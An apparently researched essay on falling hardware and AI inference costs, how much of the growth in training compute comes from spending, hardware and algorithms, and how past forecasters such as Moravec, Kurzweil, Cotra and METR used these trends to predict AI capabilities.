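| Assumption | Time for each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 57.5% | 24, 14 and 8 months | 4.7 years |
| Research effort grew as fast as Intel's | 65% | 24, 16 and 10 months | 5.8 years |
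| Doubling the effort yields only 68% more research | 66% | 24, 16 and 10 months | 5.8 years |
| Computers already contributed as in the example above | 68% | 24, 16 and 11 months | 6.2 years |

Growth speeds up in all four cases because the work per doubling increases by much less than a factor of two, so errors in the research data are unlikely to reverse the result. The weak point of this result is the assumption that computing power can replace everything else that goes into developing a chip.

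### Factories, experiments and waiting

A new generation of chips requires new machines as well as ideas. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai attributes microprocessor progress to the repeated adoption of better equipment from other companies. Bloom and colleagues count research by such companies, but not the cost of building factories or buying the finished machines. Faster researchers might design better equipment, but somebody would still have to make it, install it and get it working.

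Experiments also take time, because engineers have to process test wafers to find out whether a new material or manufacturing step works, and each wafer spends weeks in the factory. Simulation can replace some of these tests, but only for materials that people already understand well enough to simulate.

Suppose that eight of the 24 months for a doubling go on physical work that computers can't speed up, and that this work also grows by 15 percent each time. If companies don't expand their laboratories and factories to compensate, successive doublings take

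24, 18, 16, 15, 16, 17, 19, 22 and 25 months.

Progress speeds up at first, but by the ninth doubling it is slower than at the start. The first eight doublings take about 12 years instead of 16. Companies could keep the pace higher by building more laboratories and running more tests at once, but the growing input would then be equipment instead of researchers.

The calculation also extends far beyond the data. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, so it took around ten years to double. In the scenario with automated researchers, it doubles in two years, then in 14 months, then in eight months. Bloom and colleagues warn that duplication is more likely when research expands suddenly than when it grows over decades. Their estimate for chips also doesn't apply to research on AI software, which may have quite different returns.

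Finally, the formula *A*^(−*β*) makes progress harder at a constant rate and includes no physical limit. Under Ho and colleagues' ceiling, chips of the present type have about eight doublings of energy efficiency left. If efficiency and transistor counts both rose at the pace in the main estimate, chips would reach that ceiling in just over four and a half years.

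## 2018 to 2026: what AI computing costs and how much of AI's growth is hardware progress

Bloom and colleagues' measurements end in 2014, before most of today's AI chips existed. Computing on these chips has kept getting cheaper at roughly the post-war pace. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI accelerators bought 49 percent more performance each year between early 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

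To measure price-performance, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips, across 24 models, that companies bought each quarter and divided the total by what they paid in constant dollars. Price-performance rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. Because most of the gain came in that one jump, the growth rate depends on how one calculates it. Comparing the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain, or 40 percent a year, which is a doubling time of 2.1 years.

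Older chips got only slightly cheaper. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but part of that gap is Nvidia's profit, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for an H100.

### More arithmetic from each transistor

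Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications and about as many additions, but each of the two million input numbers is used in a thousand multiplications. An ordinary processor fetches instructions and numbers for a few of these steps at a time. AI accelerators have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction and reuse each number many times before fetching another. Nvidia introduced such units, which it calls tensor cores, in 2017. They let designers use more of a chip's transistors and energy for arithmetic and less for control.

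Designers also made chips calculate with fewer digits. The school method of multiplication multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors because each result adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel.

| Length of the number | Binary digits of precision | Small products per multiplication | Different bit patterns |
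|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 24 | 576 | 4.3 billion |
| 16 bits | 11 | 121 | 65,536 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 bits | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and a 1-bit number can take only two values. Training usually needs more precision than running a finished model, so developers can't use the shortest formats for everything.

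A measure of hardware progress therefore has to account for the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic throughout. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips at a fixed length of 16 bits grew 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. For its estimate of 49 percent, it multiplied each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no better. This doesn't completely remove the effect of using shorter numbers, because halving the length can more than double the speed.

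Two Nvidia chips show how much of the progress came from transistors. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. Epoch AI estimates that it performs roughly 200 times as well, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia lists 15.3 billion transistors for the P100 and 208 billion for each GPU in the GB300, about 14 times as many.

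| Quantity | Increase, 2016–25 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per GPU | 14-fold | 3.8 | 2.4 years |
| Transistors per dollar | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 6.9 years |
| Performance per transistor | 15-fold | 3.9 | 2.3 years |
| Performance per dollar | 37-fold | 5.2 | 1.7 years |

Three-quarters of the doublings in performance per dollar came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor, and a quarter from cheaper transistors. This split is rough because smaller transistors also switch faster, which raises performance per transistor without any specialization. The chip prices also include memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen faster than the table suggests.

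Programs that can't use the new units gained far less. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the newest Blackwell chip does 80 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI, about eight times as many as the P100. It costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar less than doubled in nine years. The measured gain depends heavily on how operations are counted. If all operations count equally, regardless of the length of the numbers, speed rose about 800-fold, because the P100's shortest format was 16 bits and the GB300's is 4. That is a doubling every 11 months, close to the 1.08 years that Epoch AI lists for "Huang's law", a claim about GPU speed named after Nvidia's chief executive.

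### Memory, packaging and energy

A chip's arithmetic units are useful only if data reaches them in time. According to Epoch AI, the memory bandwidth of AI chips, the amount of data they can read from memory per second, has doubled only about every four years. At that rate, bandwidth grows less than sixfold in a decade, while arithmetic speed that doubles every 2.3 years grows 20-fold.

The H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes and do about a quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, so it must do about 300 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. A language model that serves one user at a time does about one operation per byte, because for each piece of text it produces, the chip reads every two-byte weight (an adjustable number in the network) and does one multiplication and one addition with it. This leaves more than 99 percent of the arithmetic capacity unused, so companies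 that run these models process many users' requests together and use each weight they read for all of those requests.

Manufacturers have responded with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor in the same package and connected to it by thousands of short wires. Better packaging also lets them build a GPU larger than any single chip a lithography machine can print. Each Blackwell GPU, for example, joins two large chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. At the rates above, most of that growth must have come from buying more chips.

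Energy efficiency has improved about as fast as price-performance. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of the best accelerators doubles every two years. At that pace, today's type of chip would reach Ho and colleagues' energy ceiling in about 16 years instead of 21.

### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025 and uses the same price in every quarter for most chips, so it would barely show a shortage. By July 2026 there was a shortage. The Los Angeles Times article *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reported that the best GPUs and high-bandwidth memory were sold out for the rest of the year. In May, Epoch AI had reported that memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

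With memory at that share of the cost, progress in processors lowers the total only slightly. If everything except memory became 30 percent cheaper, the components would cost only 10 percent less, and a 15 percent rise in memory prices would cancel the saving.

Memory prices also swung widely in the 1990s. A memory factory takes years to build, so manufacturers can't quickly raise output when demand jumps. High prices then lead several of them to expand at once, and prices can collapse when the new factories open. The part of today's cost that comes from scarce memory is probably cyclical, although it will last as long as AI demand grows faster than manufacturers can add capacity.

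Rental prices are just as sensitive to the cycle. If an owner buys an H100 for $26,000 and rents it out 70 percent of the time over four years, they need $1.06 an hour to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity and the building. If a shortage lets them charge $3 an hour, computing becomes more expensive for the customer even though the chip is the same. A rise in rents is therefore poor evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

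Transistor prices are less likely to start falling quickly again. It took nine years for a dollar to buy 2.5 times as many transistors, and most of those years came before the shortage. By Flamm's identity, a denser manufacturing process doesn't make transistors any cheaper if the cost of a wafer rises as fast as the density. Lower demand might reduce the manufacturer's margin, but the extra processing steps would still be necessary. If wafer costs keep rising as fast as density, nearly all further gains would have to come from designs that make better use of each transistor, and storing numbers in fewer bits can add little more.

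### What made training compute grow fivefold a year

AI developers have expanded their use of hardware much faster than the hardware has improved. Epoch AI estimates in *Machine Learning Trends* that the training compute of frontier models, the most capable of their time, grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. In separate research, Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

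Compute equals the money spent multiplied by price-performance, the amount of compute each dollar buys. If compute grows fivefold and spending grows 3.5-fold, price-performance must grow by the remaining factor of 5/3.5, or about 1.43. Each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 5.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Logarithmic growth rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
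| Spending | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 78% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.43-fold | 0.36 | 22% |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 1.61 | 100% |

The implied improvement in price-performance of 43 percent a year is close to the measured 49 percent, although the estimates cover different periods. Hardware's share of compute growth depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If compute grew only fourfold a year, the same calculation would put that share at 10 percent.

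Chip sales provide a separate check. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the performance that companies bought each quarter rose 40-fold. Hardware progress accounts for 25% of that growth and spending for the rest.

This calculation counts longer training runs as spending, because using the same chips for twice as many days doubles both the compute and the cost. If runs lengthened by 20 percent a year, for example, this would account for 11 of the 78 percentage points. Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate for long. After ten years, a 100-day run would have grown to 620 days, and a developer who waited for newer chips would probably finish sooner.

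Total spending on a run can't keep growing at this rate either, since the cost would rise from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years. The table shows how much slower compute would grow if budgets stayed constant. The lowest rate, 30 percent, comes from Epoch AI's hardware database.

| Assumption | Doubling time of training compute | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 5 months | 2.9 years |
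| Constant spending, price-performance up 49% a year | 1.7 years | 11.5 years |
| Constant spending, up 43% | 1.9 years | 12.9 years |
| Constant spending, up 30% | 2.6 years | 17.6 years |

Growth in the total stock of AI computing would slow less abruptly, because companies would keep their old chips. Suppose the performance they buy each year has been growing fourfold a year, and spending then levels off while price-performance rises 49 percent a year. If nobody retires chips, the stock still grows by 112 percent in the first year, 79 percent in the second and 66 percent in the third.

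Analysts disagree about whether spending will soon level off. In August 2026, Epoch AI used the example of the AI company Anthropic to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The Los Angeles Times cites a more worrying estimate from Allianz Research that the gap between the growth of AI investment and the growth of sales was nearly 46 percent, compared with 32 percent in the telecoms bust of 2001.

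Spending and price-performance also affect each other. While chips are scarce, part of any extra spending raises prices instead of buying more chips. If spending fell, memory prices and Nvidia's margins would probably fall too, and hardware might get cheaper unusually fast for a few years. Later, chip makers would have less money for research, so this part of the self-reinforcing process would weaken.

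### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

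Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 66 percent a quarter, and slowed to 32 percent two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

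In their main example, the cost fell faster than average. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 cost 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

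Roodman and Bye also say that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing did, which matches the ratio of the logarithmic rates. But Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that their computing series stops in 2001 and that their AI prices before 2023 are extrapolations. Developers may also train models specifically for popular benchmarks, which would make the price of passing a test fall faster than the price of useful work.

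Other methods give slower declines.

| Study | What it followed | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, cited by PYMNTS | Price per token at the level of GPT-3.5 | 2022–24 | 19-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, for the best-value models | 2024–25 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Posted price per token, adjusted for ability | 2025–26 | 1.7-fold |
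| Epoch AI | Price of AI chips, adjusted for performance | 2023–25 | 1.5-fold |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) gives the lowest estimate of how fast AI services have become cheaper. It applies hedonic regression, which economists use to adjust prices for quality, to posted prices. The quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but existing models became only 7 percent cheaper a year. As with the H100, almost all the progress came from new products that offered more at a similar price.

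Zhu found that, among models on sale at the same time, one that was a standard deviation more capable typically cost 75 percent more, so offering that much more ability at an unchanged price counts as a 43 percent price cut. Roodman and Bye's method can give a much larger fall because it lets the buyer switch from an expensive frontier model to a tiny one as soon as the tiny one reaches the score. This switching explains only part of the difference, because even the price of the cheapest listing above a fixed level of ability fell only 37 to 57 percent a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level.

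The estimated fall of 40 percent a year is also uncertain, ranging from 29 to 59 percent depending on which benchmarks Zhu included and how he treated errors in measuring ability. Six benchmarks showed signs that later models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the gaps in measured ability between them, which the index depends on. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, and the 95 percent range for those months excludes a fall at its average pace. This coincided with the chip shortage, but seven months of list prices can't show whether the shortage caused it.

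### Algorithmic progress

Most of the fall in AI prices comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. For example, developers train small models on the output of large ones, and build networks that use only some of their weights for each token.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this from cheaper hardware and from competition. They first estimated how fast the cost of running a benchmark fell for models with equal scores. They then repeated the estimate for open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and run these, so many companies compete to sell access to them, and profit margins should be small. If their prices fell more slowly than prices overall, the difference suggests how much of the overall fall came from shrinking margins. Finally, they divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware. The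 table shows the results for GPQA Diamond and for a set of problems modelled on the AIME mathematics competition.

| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Stronger competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total per year | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues made a small error in the hardware factor. They used Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves 30 percent a year, but treated it as a 30 percent fall in cost, which is a 43 percent improvement in performance per dollar. Correcting this raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5. The choice of models affects the results more. These figures cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. With all open-weight models included, the cost of GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year,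 and the data are consistent with a rise. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the 90 percent range runs from a moderate rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

Estimates for training are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year with Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, and with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while Epoch AI measured the compute used to train them.

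Better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every eight months, which multiplies the effect of training compute by 2.8 a year. Actual compute also grows fivefold a year, so the combined effect is the same as a 14-fold annual increase in compute with unchanged algorithms. Spending accounts for 47 percent of this growth, algorithms for 39 percent and cheaper hardware for 13 percent. If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the combined effect would still grow fourfold a year. But researchers test new algorithms on the same scarce chips, so a fixed budget would probably slow their progress too.

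### Why cheaper tokens can mean more expensive tasks

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and newer models often use many more tokens. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer. Agents work through a task in many steps, and at each step they also reread the record of the earlier ones. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that this repeated input drives the cost of coding agents, and that token use varies widely even when the same agent repeats the same task.

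List prices can therefore be misleading. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test that uses scanned financial records, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same list prices for fresh input and for output, but an attempt cost $0.62 with Sol and $2.45 with Argon. This was mainly because Argon processed about 900,000 input tokens per attempt at full price, while nearly all of Sol's input qualified for a discount on text the provider had already stored. Claude Opus 5.5 had twice Argon's list price but cost less per attempt, at $1.56.

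A new version of a model can also cost more to use even after a price cut. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced one of its charges for stored text by 75 percent with Claude Fable 5.1. The average benchmark task still cost more than with the previous version, $3.69 compared with $3.14, because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more.

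It is unclear whether completed tasks have become cheaper overall at a given quality. Zhu included a result on this in the first version of his paper in August 2026, but withdrew it in November. He had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The cost does not move in the same direction in all three of his revised series, and the margin of error of each includes both a rise and a fall. The series cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier that Roodman and Bye used for their estimate, so they can't be used to test that estimate.

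Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. This can happen even while computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much as before. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per test.

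Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would charge for tasks of the length they complete half the time, and says that this share has not increased. Epoch AI also notes that harder tasks often need more steps. But if half the attempts fail, each success costs about 6 percent of the human price, and someone still has to check which attempts succeeded. If checking takes a skilled person an hour, the total cost is at least an hour of that person's pay, even if the tokens are free.

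## 1988 to 2026: forecasts of AI based on computing trends

Since the 1970s, people have used the falling price of computing to predict when machines will match human intelligence. They estimate how much computation a human-level system needs, extend the price trend until an affordable machine supplies that much, and read off the year. If *C* is the speed the system needs, *C*₀ is the speed that the chosen budget buys today and *H* is the halving time of the price, the wait is

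*H* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀) years.

Suppose $1,000 buys 10¹² operations per second today and a human-level system needs 10¹⁶. For $1,000 to buy that much computing, the price has to fall 10,000-fold, which means halving about 13.3 times. The table shows how long that would take for this requirement and for requirements ten times lower and higher.

| Operations per second needed | Wait if the price halves every 2 years | Wait if it halves every 3 years |
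|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 20 years | 30 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 27 years | 40 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 33 years | 50 years |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by 6.6 years at the faster pace and 10 years at the slower one, however distant the date is. An error in the halving time matters more the more distant the date is. Actual rates have also varied by more than the difference between these two paces. AI Impacts found different rates for different periods, and the same 10,000-fold fall would take 16 years at the faster rate and 40 to 64 years at the slower ones.

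### Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec based his estimate of the requirement on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot-vision programs did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckons that the retina checks a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina takes

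1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the brain at 10¹⁴. He checked this against Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10¹², about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The numbers agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no measurement of it, so the check is weak.

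His estimate had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| Year of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

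The 1998 target requires a hundred times as much computing per dollar as the 1988 one. The forecast date hardly moved, because newer data suggested that computing prices were falling faster.

The hardware forecasts have held up well. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and did about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.3 × 10¹³ per $1,000. That is a third of the 1998 target, which would be reached in about 2026 if performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates. It is also 33 times the 1988 target, which was probably met in the 2010s. These comparisons are generous because they count only the chip and only neural network arithmetic, whereas Moravec meant a complete home computer that could run any program.

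By the early 2000s, several supercomputers exceeded the 10¹³ operations per second of Moravec's 1988 estimate, but none had anything like human intelligence. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one such machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Moravec's explanation is that AI researchers couldn't use such machines. Between 1960 and 1990, he says, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold while the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, and by 1998 they could read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. The timing fits his view that hardware determines the pace of AI, although he chose the examples himself and the software was improving too.

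In *Rise of the Robots*, he also allowed for a delay, expecting machines that run 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the hardware would become cheap.

Moravec underestimated how much developers would spend on AI. He thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. But he noted in the same paper that developers can train a program once on a large computer and then copy it to any number of small ones. This is why AI companies can afford enormous training runs.

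### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he expected $1,000 to buy this much computing power around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037. He estimated that simulating every connection between neurons in detail would require 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Because the doubling time on his curve keeps shrinking, that thousandfold increase would take only about eight years, compared with twenty at a steady two years per doubling.

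Kurzweil's hardware forecast was far too high. In 2023, $1,000 spent on the H100 bought 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, one three-hundredth of what he expected. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed but still leaves a 150-fold shortfall. Even a chip with 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, as Google's later TPU v6e has, would have fallen short by a factor of 50. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* reports a similar gap of two orders of magnitude in data that Kurzweil himself collected.

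Kurzweil wrongly expected computing power per dollar to double more and more quickly. His curve gives 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005, so reaching 10¹⁶ by 2023 required a doubling every year. From that starting point to the H100, computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years, close to the average for the whole century. If it keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2037, when Kurzweil expected that much computing power to cost one cent.

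He also forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. That date has not arrived, but programs that converse fluently were in wide use by 2023, even though hardware was still far behind his schedule. Their developers used more expensive computers rather than wait for a $1,000 machine.

Language models learned from huge amounts of text, which also differs from the approach Kurzweil described. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of this research with the pace of hardware progress, so he had no basis for saying that the two would be ready together.

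AI Impacts also questions Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, for the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability. He calculated that by then the computers built each year would have a billion times the power of all human brains. By his own figures, yearly production would match all human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why the transformation should come only after another billionfold increase.

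### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a machine must run to think like a person, but a neural network also has to be trained. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ operations. The 2004 supercomputer that met Moravec's earlier requirement would have needed about 300 years to perform them.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated compute as a key bottleneck so that forecasters could work with a quantity they can measure.

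Her "anchors" are guesses at the requirement based on the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, the computation all animals' nervous systems did over evolution, the brain's processing power, and the amount of information in the genome. She combined them into a range of requirements, each with a probability. To estimate when developers could meet the requirement, she projected the price of compute, the budget for the largest training run, and the compute that better algorithms save. She estimated about an 8 percent chance that enough compute would be available by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

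Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022 from superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The last column gives the recent estimates used in earlier parts of this history.

| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters, from 2024 | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
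| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
| Halving time of the compute needed for a given result | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Most of the difference comes from the first two rows. So far, recent rates have been faster than both forecasts on every row, though this is not a full test because the forecasts run for decades.

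Cotra revised her inputs in 2022. Her reference chip was outdated, and its successor was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together, these corrections made compute 6 to 14 times cheaper. This moves her forecast date less than it would have moved Moravec's, because she also expects spending to grow and algorithms to improve as prices fall. If falling prices and growing spending each double the available compute every 2.5 years, and better algorithms double it every three, a tenfold error in the price moves the date by about three years, compared with about eight if only prices changed. Cotra brought her median forward by ten years, to 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

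Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra was close on prices and spending but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. It relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared her assumptions and those of Tom Davidson's later model with data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra expected better algorithms to multiply the effect of compute by 1.3 a year, but the actual factor was about 3. With hardware and spending included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold under her assumptions. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for three-quarters of that error. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

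Her hardware forecast was therefore slightly cautious, and her date was probably too late. Nobody can yet say whether her anchors were right, because transformative AI has not arrived.

### Where the algorithms come from

The oldest objection to such forecasts is that fast computers are useless without the right programs. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argued that computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The supercomputers of the early 2000s seem to support his view, since they had the speed Moravec had said AI needed, but nobody knew what AI programs to run on them.

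But learning algorithms can find much of what programmers once had to work out, though they need a great deal of computing to do it. Moravec noticed an early example in programs that read printed letters. When common computers ran at 10 million instructions per second, these programs relied on features that people had designed. At 100 million, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Language models learn far more from examples and need far more computing. Training GPT-3 on the computers McCarthy thought sufficient would have taken three billion years.

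The strongest evidence for this reply is that AI kept improving fairly regularly as developers increased training compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected Cotra's whole method because he expected some new approach to make her calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such approach had appeared by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than she did.

Although scaling has succeeded, hardware trends alone are not enough to forecast AI. Much of the growth in effective compute came from better algorithms, and Cotra couldn't have predicted how fast they would improve from computing prices. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, warned that her complicated model depended on one or two rough guesses. He thought the crucial guess was that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned algorithms only in passing.

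### Measuring the length of tasks

A forecaster can avoid guessing the requirement by measuring what AI systems do and extending that trend instead. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. It assumes that a system's chance of success falls smoothly as the time people need gets longer. One way to write such a curve is

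*P* = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*],

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The system's 50 percent time horizon is *h*, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the system completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, and the system itself may finish much faster.

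In METR's data, the time horizon doubled every 207 days over 2019–2025, and every 89 days since 2024. Growing from 16 hours to one working month (167 hours) requires 3.4 doublings, which would take 23 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one. Reaching one working year (2,000 hours) would take four years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Few of the tasks are that long. If a set contains only five such tasks, one extra success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. When a system completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the range of the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

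That shape is also doubtful for shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that equal multiples of human time add equal difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the speed-up since 2024 may come from measuring difficulty in human time.

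The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded at a task, or a rough estimate if nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for the small number of people per task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the slower rate. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the slope wrong too.

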